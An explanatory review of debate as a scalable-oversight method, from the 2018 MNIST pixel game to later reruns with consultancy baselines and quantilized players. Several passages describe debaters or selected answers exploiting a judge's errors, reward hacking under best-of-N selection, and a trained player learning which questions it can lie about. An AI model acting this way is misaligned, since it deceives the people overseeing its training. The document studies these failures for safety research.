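# From the MNIST Pixel Debate to Debates Between Language Models: What Carried Over

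## What a debate experiment tests and how it is scored

AI safety via debate is a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue over a question in front of a judge weaker than either of them, and each is rewarded for winning the judge's verdict. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, set out the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to address a problem with supervision. Developers often train a model by having people rate its outputs and adjusting the model towards those that earn high ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This works as long as the raters can tell a good output from a bad one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when they cannot, RLHF trains models to sound truthful whether or not they are. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem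 of supervising a system whose answers the supervisor cannot check.

A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block. They cannot demonstrate others, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, but can recognise when the robot gets it right. Irving and his co-authors were concerned with a harder kind of task, where even a finished answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but that criticism may itself be wrong. Debate is therefore a game in which the first system can reply to the criticism, the second can answer the reply, and so on.

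### The game

The 2018 version has five steps:

1. Both players receive a question.
2. Each player states its answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The players take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. One player's win is the other's loss, and each plays to maximise its chance of winning.

A player cannot change its answer after step 2, a rule known as precommitment. The players argue during training, where the debate provides the reward. Once trained, the system can stop after step 2 and give its answer, so the user may never see a debate.

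Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a player who lies will tend to lose to one who exposes the lie, so training should push both players towards honest answers. Irving and colleagues offered this as an empirical claim, which might be true for some questions and judges and false for others.

The literature on language models also uses "debate" for a different method, multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question separately, read one another's answers, revise their own and finally take a majority vote. There is no outside judge and no reward for winning. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared this method with a plain vote on seven benchmarks. For a small Qwen model, average accuracy was 72% for a single copy, 77% for a vote among five copies without discussion,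 and 74% for the best variant in which the five talked first. The comparison is useful for understanding how to pool answers, but it has no bearing on whether a weak judge can tell which of two stronger opponents is right.

### Why a short exchange might be enough

Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice, the first player, says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes two weeks. They go on until one player has nothing left that could change the judge's mind. All the possible arguments and replies about every destination form a huge tree, and the debate follows only one path down it. The path is still informative, because at each fork a player chose the branch they thought hardest to answer. If Alice had had a better objection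 to Bali than the passport, she would have used it. Alice is likewise not allowed to switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Bali beat Alaska.

Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing resources they need, can describe this setup exactly. The human judge becomes a procedure H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. H alone can answer the questions in the class P. If one player, Alice, can supply evidence x for H to check, H can answer the questions in NP. If an opponent, Bob, can then reply with y, the problem is whether Alice has some x that H accepts for every y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where q is the question being debated. Each further round adds a quantifier. When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play answers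 every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is counting the primes below an enormous number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which together imply a count for the upper half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, so Bob picks a half with a false count, and they repeat the process on that half until a single number remains that H can test.

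More recent theory suggests that the judge can do even less of the work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit of s logic gates computes the answer, the judge needs to inspect at most log s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates. One player writes down the output of every gate, the other points to a gate that is wrong, and the judge checks that gate.

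The theorems assume players with unlimited computing power and a judge who never misapplies a rule, so they are not results about people. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, add that the 2018 framework needed an honest player able to simulate deterministic AI systems. Irving and colleagues called the complexity results only analogies. They inferred that there is some threshold of judging ability above which the strength of the players is the only practical limit, but left open whether humans are above it. They also worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. The theory still does not account for such biases. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) models human judgment as an oracle that answers yes or no to each question, unaffected by how an argument is worded. But wording can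 sway a person even when every piece of evidence is true, which is the concern of *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026).

### Knowing more and thinking better

A debate experiment needs players who are more capable than the judge. In 2018 such players hardly existed, since people were still better than machines at most tasks. Irving and colleagues instead showed the players something the judge could not see and limited how much of it they could pass on. This set-up, usually called an information gap, replaces "thinks better" with "knows more", in their words. They hid a handwritten digit from the judge and let the players reveal a few pixels. Michael and colleagues hid a science-fiction story and let the players quote up to about 1.8% of it per round. Because the story was fiction, the judge could not rely on general knowledge.

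With a capability gap, the judge sees everything the players see but is worse at the task. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (LLMs are large language models), argued for such experiments on the grounds that future systems will surpass people in reasoning and skill as well as in what they have read. The difficulty is showing that the gap exists. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had each model attempt the problems alone; in one pairing, on abstract grid puzzles, the debater solved 62.5% and the judge 12.5%. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, relied on general benchmark rankings, which they admit are a limited measure. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable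 Oversight Mechanisms*, gave a calculator to the players but not to the judge.

What a good result means depends on the gap between the debaters and the judge. A judge who does better on questions about a hidden story may have improved only because the debaters found the right passage for them. Elasky and colleagues suspect that this explains part of debate's earlier success, because its advantage shrinks once the judge can read the passage. When nothing is hidden, any improvement has to come from arguments that help the judge check an answer they can already see, which is closer to the situation Irving and colleagues were worried about. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving conceded that the debaters must be better than the judge in some way, that in the tests so far they had more knowledge, and that for reasoning tasks the advantage may be something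 else.

### Three scores

In the proposal, the players choose their own answers, so neither has to lie and both may defend the same answer. Most experimenters instead assign the correct answer to one player and a wrong answer to the other, partly because human players might otherwise tell the truth simply because they prefer to. They reason that if the honest player beats any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained to win would become honest. Whether assigning sides makes for a fair comparison is disputed.

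Experimenters report one or more of three scores. Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge chooses the correct answer. Honest win rate is the share of debates won by the player assigned the correct answer. Answer accuracy, also called proposer, generator or selection accuracy, is the share of questions on which a player proposes a correct answer, whatever the judge decides. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) measures judge accuracy on debates between two copies of the same model, to keep a difference in skill from biasing the result.

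Honest win rate and judge accuracy can differ. In a hypothetical quiz of 100 questions with four options each, one player argues for the correct option and the other for a wrong one. The judge names a winner and then writes down its own answer. The honest player wins 80 debates, but in 15 of those the judge thinks both cases were poor and writes down a third option. The honest win rate is 80%, but judge accuracy is 65%. If the judge had to choose between the two debated options, the scores would be equal, which is why many papers report only one of them.

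Now let one player write its own answers while the other attacks them, with the judge accepting or rejecting each answer:

| Invented figures, 100 questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers proposed | 60 | 75 |
| Correct answers the judge accepts | 54 | 35 |
| Wrong answers the judge rejects | 30 | 24 |
| Answer accuracy | 60% | 75% |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 59% |

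Training has improved the answers, but it has also taught the critic to use such a damning tone that the judge rejects good work. This is judge exploitation, which means winning because of the judge's systematic errors rather than by being right. Someone who looked only at the answers would miss it.

The reverse also happens and is more worrying. The research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N selection, drawing N candidates and keeping the one a judge model found most convincing. On programming problems without a critic, the selected answers won more often but were correct less often as N increased. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (RLAIF is the variant of RLHF in which a model gives the ratings), found that reward also rose while answer accuracy fell when they trained a model against a judge without an opponent.

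Judge accuracy can also overstate how well oversight works. A judge that believes everything it hears is right exactly as often as the player it listens to. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that one Claude model, free to pick a side on grade-school mathematics, picked the correct one more than 90% of the time, so a judge that always believed it would have scored above 90% without providing any oversight. They prefer to measure how much more the judge believes a player arguing for the truth than the same player arguing for a falsehood. If the judge gives the true claim a probability of 0.8 and the false claim 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, about 0.29. Elasky and colleagues guard against a related distortion with a measure that gives equal weight to the judge's performance on right and wrong answers.

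### Baselines and judges

A judge accuracy of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the judge would have been without the debate. The simplest baseline is a blind judge, who sees the question and the candidate answers but no debate and no source material. Under an information gap, this baseline is easy to beat because the debate supplies facts that the blind judge lacks. It is much harder to beat under a capability gap, where the blind judge already has the whole problem. A judge with full access, who reads the hidden story and answers directly, gives a rough upper limit on accuracy. Carro and colleagues use no separate blind group and instead record each judge's answer before and after the debate.

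In the third baseline, consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a worst-case version of RLHF, because half the time the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer and nobody is there to object. They doubled the consultant's length limit so that the judge could read as much per round as in a debate. But consultancy is easy to beat. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that a win for debate shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Some later studies therefore use open consultancy, where the consultant picks the answer it defends.

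The judge may be a person or a model, and a model judge may be frozen or trained. A frozen judge keeps the same weights while the debaters optimise against it, though it may have been trained extensively beforehand. The 2018 judge, for example, learned to recognise digits from random pixels before the debates began. A trained judge has learned from the debates it has to decide, using known correct answers. Irving and colleagues thought that training the judge together with the debaters would make a particularly bad test, because it assumes the knowledge of the truth that debate is supposed to do without. Freezing the judge avoids this problem but leaves any systematic error in place for the debaters to find.

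The proposal was written for human judges. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post announcing the paper, said that the judges should eventually be humans, or models trained from sparse human judgments. But people are slow and expensive, and a training run may need more verdicts than any group can give. Even in an experiment that involved no training, Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from human judges and more than 75,000 from models.

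## The 2018 pixel game on handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 could not hold a debate worth judging, so Irving, Christiano and Amodei tested their idea on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels with light strokes on a black background. Two players see the whole image. The judge sees only four or six pixels, which the players choose, and uses them to decide which player has named the digit correctly. In the blog post, they described the full image as a stand-in for information beyond human scale, and each pixel as a stand-in for one point in a conversation.

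### A judge that knows only scattered pixels

Irving and colleagues trained the judge before any debate took place. It is a convolutional network, the usual kind of neural network for images, with an architecture taken from a beginners' tutorial for Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow. TensorFlow's *cnn_mnist.py* (2016) applies 32 small filters to the image, halves the resolution, applies 64 more filters to the result and halves the resolution again. A layer of 1,024 units follows, and then ten outputs, which are raw scores, or logits, for the ten digits. A higher logit means a stronger prediction for that digit.

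Only the input differs from the tutorial. The judge receives two grids instead of an image. One marks which pixels the players have revealed, and the other gives the brightness of those pixels and zero everywhere else. There were no players during training, so the pixels were chosen at random from the nonzero ones, which make up the strokes of the digit. One judge was trained on six pixels at a time, over 30,000 batches of 128 samples, and reached an accuracy of 59.4%. Another was trained on four, over 50,000 batches, and reached 48.2%. Random guessing among ten digits would score about 10%.

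Irving and colleagues then froze the judge, following a method from research on machine teaching. In *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) studied a teacher network that picks examples and a student network that guesses the concept behind them. When the two trained together, the networks could settle on any private code, so a picture of a giraffe might come to mean "dog". The researchers got sensible teaching by training the student on random examples and then freezing it before the teacher began to learn. In a task where the concept was a rectangle and the examples were points inside it, the teacher learned to give two opposite corners, as people tend to do. Examples did not become more readable when the student was trained on random examples but then kept learning alongside the teacher, so the freezing made the difference. In the pixel game, a frozen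 judge treats a pixel in the top right corner as evidence for whichever digits usually have ink there, and the players cannot change that.

### One game

One player is honest and always claims the true digit, while the other must claim a wrong one. Both state their labels before the first move and then take turns revealing a nonzero pixel, three each in the six-pixel game and two each in the four-pixel game. They cannot misreport a pixel. The judge then computes a logit for each of the ten digits from the revealed pixels, and the player whose label has the higher logit wins, regardless of the other eight logits.

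The blog post describes a game played on an image of a 5. Alice, the liar, claims that it is a 6, and Bob claims that it is a 5. Alice reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, which could also be part of a 6. Bob reveals pixels in the top right corner, where the 5 has its horizontal bar and most 6s have nothing. After six pixels the judge favours 5, and Bob wins. All the pixels Alice revealed were really in the image, so she could mislead the judge only by choosing which ones to show.

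Irving and colleagues also ran a version without precommitment. The liar names no digit, the judge picks the digit with the highest of all ten logits, and any wrong answer is a win for the liar. Alice could start by hinting at a 6 and finish by hinting at a 3, depending on what Bob showed in between. They included this harder version for illustration, since their proposal requires players to stick to their answers.

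### How the players choose their pixels

Both players choose their moves with Monte Carlo tree search, not a trained network. The search tries many possible continuations of the game, concentrating on those that have gone well so far. It runs 10,000 rollouts before each move. Each rollout starts from the current position, follows one sequence of moves for both sides down to a leaf of the tree, and has the judge score the pixels revealed there. The player then makes the move that the rollouts tried most often.

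Within a rollout the search has to balance pixels with a good record against pixels it has hardly tried. Irving and colleagues used a rule from the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which gives each candidate pixel a bonus:

U(s, a) = c · P · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

In this formula, s is the position, the pixels revealed so far, and a is the candidate pixel. N(s, a) is the number of rollouts so far in which a was picked from s, and the sum under the root is the number in which any pixel b was picked from s. The constant c, which Irving and colleagues set to 1, controls how much the search explores. P is a prior, an initial estimate of how promising a pixel is. AlphaGo Zero gets its priors from a trained network. Irving and colleagues had no such network, so they gave every pixel the same prior, 1 divided by the number of nonzero pixels in the image.

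For a digit with 150 nonzero pixels and a position that 10,000 rollouts have passed through, a pixel no rollout has tried gets a bonus of √10,000/150, or about 0.67. After nine tries the bonus falls to 0.07, and after a thousand it is nearly zero.

The paper gives only the bonus, U(s, a), but the rule also needs an estimate of each move's value. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) gives the full version, in which the search picks the move with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where Q is the move's estimated value, based on the rollouts that went through it. Without Q, and with the same prior for every pixel, the search would always pick the pixel it had tried least. The visit counts would end up nearly equal, so choosing the most-visited move would be close to random. The players would then have done no better than random pixels, and who went first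 would not have mattered. The results below rule that out, so the program must have used the outcomes of its rollouts.

The search plays strongly, but its opening moves are estimates. With 150 pixels to choose from, there are about ten trillion ways to play a six-pixel game. Even the first two moves allow 22,350 combinations, more than the 10,000 rollouts available for the opening. By the last move only 145 pixels remain, and the search can test all of them, so its play at the end of the game is practically exact.

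### Nine lies for every image

When the liar must commit to a label, its best choice depends on the image. Irving and colleagues therefore played nine games for each image, one for each wrong digit, and counted the liar as the winner for that image if it won any of them.

This makes search errors harmful to the honest player. If perfect play would win all nine games but the search blunders in 2% of them, the honest player loses 17% of the images it should have won (1 − 0.98⁹). To reduce this effect, Irving and colleagues played each lie three times with different random seeds and averaged the results before taking the liar's best. For each image and order of play, that comes to 27 games of six moves, or 1.62 million rollouts. Averaging raised the honest win rate from 87.7% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 83.8% to 85.2% with four, so the main result hardly depends on it.

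### The results

| Pixels revealed | Who moves first | Judge accuracy, random pixels | Honest win rate, no precommitment | Honest win rate, precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | honest player | | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | liar | | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | mean of both | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | honest player | | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | liar | | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | mean of both | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

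With precommitment and six pixels, debate lowers the judge's error rate from 40.6% with random pixels to 11.1%. With four pixels, the error rate falls from 51.8% to 14.8%. The judge does far better with debate even though half of the pixels come from a player who is trying to mislead it. Irving and colleagues' explanation was that an image is likely to contain more pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly support a lie.

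The player who moves second does better in every row. Irving and colleagues explain this with a strategy-stealing argument from game theory. Suppose the honest player has a plan that wins when it moves first. It could use the same plan when moving second by always ignoring the liar's latest pixel. It opens with the same pixel it would have played first, then answers each of the liar's pixels one turn late. The judge looks only at the final set of pixels, not their order, so the plan still wins. The argument skips over the case where the liar has already revealed the pixel the plan calls for. The same reasoning applies to the liar, so moving second should never hurt either player.

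Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, made the point more general. They built a mathematical model of debate inspired by the pixel game, in which players reveal "features" of the world one at a time and a judge updates its beliefs. One player wants the judge's final estimate to be high and the other wants it low. For any function φ,

max over x of min over y of φ(x, y) ≤ min over y of max over x of φ(x, y).

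On the left, the player who wants a high value chooses x first, and the opponent answers with the y that makes the value lowest. On the right, that player chooses x after seeing y. The right side is never smaller than the left, so choosing second is never a disadvantage.

The inequality gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Without precommitment, the order of play changes the honest player's win rate by 17.4 percentage points with four pixels and 14.1 with six, compared with about 3 in both cases with precommitment. A likely reason is that an uncommitted liar who moves last can see all the pixels already revealed and push the judge towards whichever of the nine wrong digits is closest to winning. In the worst case, when the honest player went first with four pixels, it won 51.0% of the time, barely more than the 48.2% for random pixels.

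### Is 59.4% the right yardstick?

For random pixels, the table gives the accuracy of a judge choosing among ten digits, but for precommitted debates it gives win rates in a contest between two labels. Random guessing between two labels is right 50% of the time, so the debates might seem to have had an easier test.

Having the judge compare only two digits does not by itself raise the honest player's score, because the honest player must beat all nine possible lies to win an image. For any set of revealed pixels m, the judge gives each digit d a logit z_d(m). The honest player, who claims the true digit t, beats the lie d when z_t(m) > z_d(m). Beating all nine lies therefore requires z_t(m) to be larger than every other logit, which is also the condition for the judge to name the right digit when choosing freely among ten. If the players showed the same six random pixels against every lie,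 the honest player would win 59.4% of the images, so that is the correct baseline for both versions of the debate.

In a real debate the pixels are not the same against every lie, and this is where precommitment helps. Return to the image of a 5, and let the honest player reveal just one pixel. The bar at the top right tells against a 6, but a 3 has ink there too. The upright stroke at the upper left tells against a 3, but a 6 has ink there. With invented logits, the position might look like this:

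| Pixel the honest player reveals | Logit for 5 (true) | Logit for 6 | Logit for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top right | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Upper left | 4 | 5 | 1 |

If the liar has committed to 6 or 3, the honest player wins by 4 to 1. It reveals the top right pixel against a 6 and the top left pixel against a 3. If the liar hasn't committed to an answer, the honest player loses with either pixel, because the judge answers 3 after the top right pixel and 6 after the top left.

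Without precommitment, the honest player needs one plan that works against all lies (∃ plan ∀ lie, in the notation of the complexity argument). With precommitment, it needs only some plan for each lie (∀ lie ∃ plan). Any plan that wins without precommitment also wins all nine of the easier games, one for each wrong digit, so with perfect play precommitment never makes the honest player lose an image it would otherwise have won. Precommitment also reduces how much a short debate has to cover, since three pixels may be plenty to exclude one digit but are few for excluding nine.

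In the table, letting the players choose the pixels accounts for a gain of 15.0 points with six pixels (59.4% to 74.4%) and 11.5 points with four (48.2% to 59.7%). These figures compare the random-pixel test with debate without precommitment, and in both the judge picks the top logit of ten. Precommitment, which limits what the liar may claim, adds another 14.5 points with six pixels and 25.5 with four. In the four-pixel game, that is more than two-thirds of the total improvement. Irving and colleagues called precommitment crucial, which fits their argument for short debates.

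### Why the successful lies are eights and nines

The judge's errors have no obvious pattern when it sees six random pixels, but most of the errors that remain with debate occur when the liar claims 8 or 9. It is particularly easy for the liar to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9.

Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that players may reveal only nonzero pixels. Closing the two gaps in a 5, at the upper right and the lower left, roughly turns it into an 8, and closing the top of a 4 turns it into a 9. Nearly all the ink in a 5 could therefore also belong to an 8, and the 5 differs mainly in having empty space where an 8 would have a stroke. The honest player can see that space but cannot reveal it, because its pixels are zero. The lie in the other direction should be much harder, because if the image is an 8 and the liar claims 5, the honest player can reveal a stroke that a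 5 lacks.

The judge's training probably contributes too, because it leads the judge to treat pixels chosen by two opponents as if they were a random sample. Someone who knew the rules and had to decide between an 8 and a 5 would expect the player claiming 8, if right, to reveal a pixel from the stroke that closes the loop. If no such pixel appeared, they would take that as good evidence for a 5. The 2018 judge could not reason this way. It learned from random pixels, where a missing pixel means only that it wasn't selected, and its input does not include the players' claims or who revealed which pixel.

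A frozen judge's accuracy on random pixels measures its average quality, but a liar with 10,000 rollouts needs to find only one weak spot. Irving and colleagues gave the players full access to the judge on the test images, and acknowledged that the judge, unlike the players, still made generalisation errors. The liar therefore probably wins some games by exploiting the judge's errors, and others because the available pixels really are ambiguous. The published figures do not separate the two.

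### What the design leaves out

The players in this game present evidence but never argue about it, and the judge alone decides what it means. In the vacation example, Bob could answer Alice's objection about the passport. In the pixel game, he could reveal another pixel but could not explain why Alice's pixel is misleading. Much of the difficulty in a real dispute is in working out what follows from facts that both sides accept.

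The players also cannot state anything false. They can deceive or refute only by choosing which pixels to reveal, which makes the game a narrow test of the central claim. Kovařík and Carey also leave false statements out of their model, reasoning that a lie is a bad move if the opponent can point it out and the judge can then check and penalise it. That is reasonable where the judge has some way to check. In the pixel game, the rules guarantee that every revealed pixel is genuine, so the game cannot show what happens when the judge has to take a debater's word.

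Their model also shows how little a short game guarantees. They prove that debate leads to the true answer if each player can make at least as many statements as there are features bearing on the question, because the honest player can then reveal everything relevant without help. Three pixels per player is far below that number when a digit may have 150. Success in the pixel game therefore depends on digits being redundant enough that a few well-chosen pixels can identify them. The questions people care about may not be redundant in the same way.

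The pixel game also used search in place of trained debaters. Search with direct access to the judge approximates what ideal debaters would do, and Irving and colleagues wanted this because it removes the players' learning errors from the result. But their proposal is to train debaters, and training can go wrong in ways that search cannot. They described one possible cycle: both systems learn to be honest, lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one of them starts lying again and wins for a while. This cycle can't occur in the pixel game because the search starts afresh on every image.

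The game also has no answer accuracy to report, because the experimenters assigned the roles and the honest player never chose its label. The hope that training to win produces honesty depends on honesty beating every lie, and on 11.1% of the images some lie wins. A player free to choose its label could learn to tell the truth about most digits but call certain 5s an 8. An overall win rate of 88.9% does not rule this out. Such behavior would be a problem for a training method, because the system would learn from the reward which questions it can safely lie about.

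A neural network judged all of these games, and it resembled a human judge only in having less information than the players. It had no prior beliefs about the digit, did not get tired, and could not be swayed by a confident tone, so the experiment has no bearing on belief bias. Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, but they played that game only informally. They called the digit experiment preliminary and said it would take much more research to find out whether debate works with people.

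The last gap is that Irving and colleagues compared debate only with random pixels. A debate differs from random pixels in two ways: someone who can see the whole image picks the evidence, and someone else opposes them. An honest player choosing all six pixels alone would, with perfect play, do at least as well as in the debate, since it could reveal any set of pixels that a winning debate ends with. A liar choosing all six alone would presumably mislead the judge often. The case for debate rests on what an opponent adds when the judge doesn't know whether a player is honest, and measuring that requires comparing debate with a one-sided game that has the same judge and number of pixels. The 2018 paper has no such game, so its results cannot show how much of the rise from 59.4% to 88.9% came from better-chosen evidence and how much from having an opponent. *Quantilized debate and consultancy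 in image environments*, a later rerun, adds a one-sided game.

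## Later versions of the pixel game, with a one-sided baseline and trained judges

In 2019 Vojtěch Kovařík and several collaborators rebuilt the 2018 game and got similar win rates for the honest player. They then varied the number of pixels (four, six or ten) and the strength of the players, from random choice to 100,000 rollouts per move. The honest player won more often in longer games. They also tried Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing in ten categories. The honest player did somewhat worse there, probably because clothes fill more of the picture than digits do, which makes the tree of possible games much larger and harder to search.

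Moving second was a huge advantage for weak players, but the advantage mostly disappeared as the search got stronger. This is compatible with the strategy-stealing argument, which implies only that moving second never hurts a perfect player. Kovařík's group suspected that a weak search is more reliable one move ahead than several, which favours whoever moves last. If they are right, part of the order effect in the 2018 results comes from imperfect search. The evidence is thin, because they used only 100 images at the two strongest settings, and with so few a win rate of 75% has a standard error of more than four points.

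They also built a system that learns from the verdicts, which the 2018 experiment lacked. A neural network takes the whole digit as input and proposes a label, two search players debate that label in front of a six-pixel judge, and the network is updated towards the label only if the label wins. The network is never given the correct labels. Training was stable, and the network ended up more accurate than the honest player's win rate in the same debates. This can happen because the network learns from many debates. If the true label survives 60% of debates about a certain kind of image and each wrong label survives 10%, the true label is reinforced more than any other, and the network can learn to name it every time. But if one particular wrong label survives more often than the true one, the network would learn the wrong label. The correct labels also entered the system indirectly, because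 the judge had learned from them beforehand.

### When the truth wins in theory

A high average win rate for the truth can be misleading. A true answer might beat 99.9% of randomly chosen rivals and still lose to one wrong answer, which a player trained to win will look for. Kovařík and Carey therefore evaluate a debate by the answers players give in equilibrium, when neither can gain by changing strategy. They call a debate truth-promoting if all of these answers are correct.

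In their model, the question asks for some number f between 0 and 1 that depends on the features of the world. Both players know every feature. They state their answers, a₁ and a₂, and then take turns until each has revealed N features. The judge knows how likely each possible world is and works out f̂, the expected value of f given the revealed features. The first player receives

|f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|

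and the second player receives the negative of that, so the player whose answer is closer to the judge's estimate wins.

Take a question that depends on three features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, where the answer f is 1 if all three are 1 and otherwise 0. Suppose all three are 1. Before the debate, the judge's estimate of the probability that f is 1 is 1/8. The honest player can raise it to 1/4 by revealing one feature, to 1/2 by revealing a second and to 1 by revealing the third. The other player has no evidence against the claim and doesn't need any, because it can spend its turns on irrelevant features.

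The true answer wins when each player can reveal three features, but with only two the judge ends at 1/2, and an honest player who answered 1 scores −1/2 against an opponent who answered 1/2. Both players therefore do best by answering 1/2, which is wrong. In general, if a question depends on even one more feature than a player can reveal, the error can be as large as the scale allows. Asking whether the number of 1s is odd or even gives bad results even on average, because the judge stays at 1/2 until the last relevant feature is revealed. Kovařík and Carey also construct questions where one player can raise a doubt with a single feature and force the other to spend several turns answering it.

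The model gives better results when pieces of evidence depend less on each other. If the features are independent evidence for or against a claim, their weights add up on a log-odds scale, so each player reveals its strongest evidence and the order of play makes no difference. The judge's remaining error is the difference between the total weights of the evidence each side has not revealed, which may be small after a few rounds. Similarly, a short debate gets close to the truth without covering everything if players reveal features bit by bit and each feature matters at most half as much as the one before.

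Kovařík and Carey suggest swapping the order of play as a practical check. If this changes the outcome a lot, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. By that test, the 2018 game without precommitment looks bad at 10,000 rollouts and better with stronger players. Passing the test is only weak evidence that a debate promotes truth, because in the three-feature example the order makes no difference and the answer is still wrong.

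Like the 2018 judge, this judge updates on each feature as if nobody had selected it. In the example with two reveals each, its update doesn't account for the honest player choosing to reveal two 1s while the other player revealed something else.

### Adding a consultant

The 2026 rerun used a one-sided game in which one player, the proposer, names a label. Each picture was divided into 36 cells, and the judge saw four. In consultancy, the proposer chooses all four cells. In two-turn debate, the proposer chooses two and an opponent chooses the other two. In four-turn debate, they alternate one cell at a time. A computer can score all 58,905 ways to choose four cells out of 36, so the players could use exact search against a frozen judge.

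The proposer has no instruction to be honest and names whichever label will get the best score from the judge, so experimenters can now measure how often its answer is correct. The consultancy is therefore open, which makes it a harder baseline than the consultancy with assigned answers in the earlier experiments that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews.

The experimenters used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They also made a "whitened" version of each dataset, in which every class has the same average picture and the same correlations between pixels. A linear classifier does no better than chance on these versions, so any success depends on subtler patterns.

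The frozen judge was again a small convolutional network trained on random evidence. It recognised 60.6% of the MNIST digits from four random cells, while a similar network that saw whole pictures recognised 99.2%. To check whether four cells were too few, the experimenters had an oracle choose the cells that made the judge most confident in the whole-picture network's answer. The judge then also recognised 99.2%. Four cells are therefore nearly always enough if they are the right ones, but it is still an open question whether either game gives the players a reason to show them.

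### Players that don't try too hard

The experimenters made the players quantilizers so they could vary how hard the players optimised. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to agents that always take the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their probability under the base distribution. It imitates the base distribution when q = 1 and becomes a full maximiser as q approaches 0.

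A quantilizer picks from the top fraction q of actions in a base distribution, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was there. This limits how strange its behaviour can get. If it picks from the top 10%, its expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains. The limit is only useful if the base distribution is fairly safe. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks and games where the score differed from what the designer wanted. They did better than agents trained to maximise the score, but clearly beat imitation on only one task.

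In the pixel game, the base distribution is uniform over the available cells. A consultant with q = 0.1 names the label whose top 10% of masks (sets of four cells) have the highest average score, then shows the judge one of those roughly 5,890 masks at random. At q = 1 the average covers all 58,905 masks, so the weakest consultant reports what the judge would conclude from averaging over every possible view of the picture. This is much more accurate than using one random view, and on MNIST it gives the right answer 93.5% of the time.

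The players in a debate apply the same rule to each move, and each knows exactly how random the later moves will be. They understand the position perfectly and are weak because their choices are partly random, unlike a weak human player, who misjudges the position.

### What the opponent prevents

The table gives the share of correct answers, in percent. The last two columns show answer accuracy for players at full strength.

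| Images | Judge, one random mask | Average over all masks | Consultancy | Four-turn debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.6 | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 |
| MNIST, whitened | 58.0 | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 66.7 | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, whitened | 55.6 | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3 | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.0 | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 |

As the consultant gets stronger, its answers get worse on all six sets of images, by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points. Debate changes much less, ending between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above the average over all masks. At full strength, two-turn and four-turn debate both beat consultancy on every set, by 4.8 to 22.9 points.

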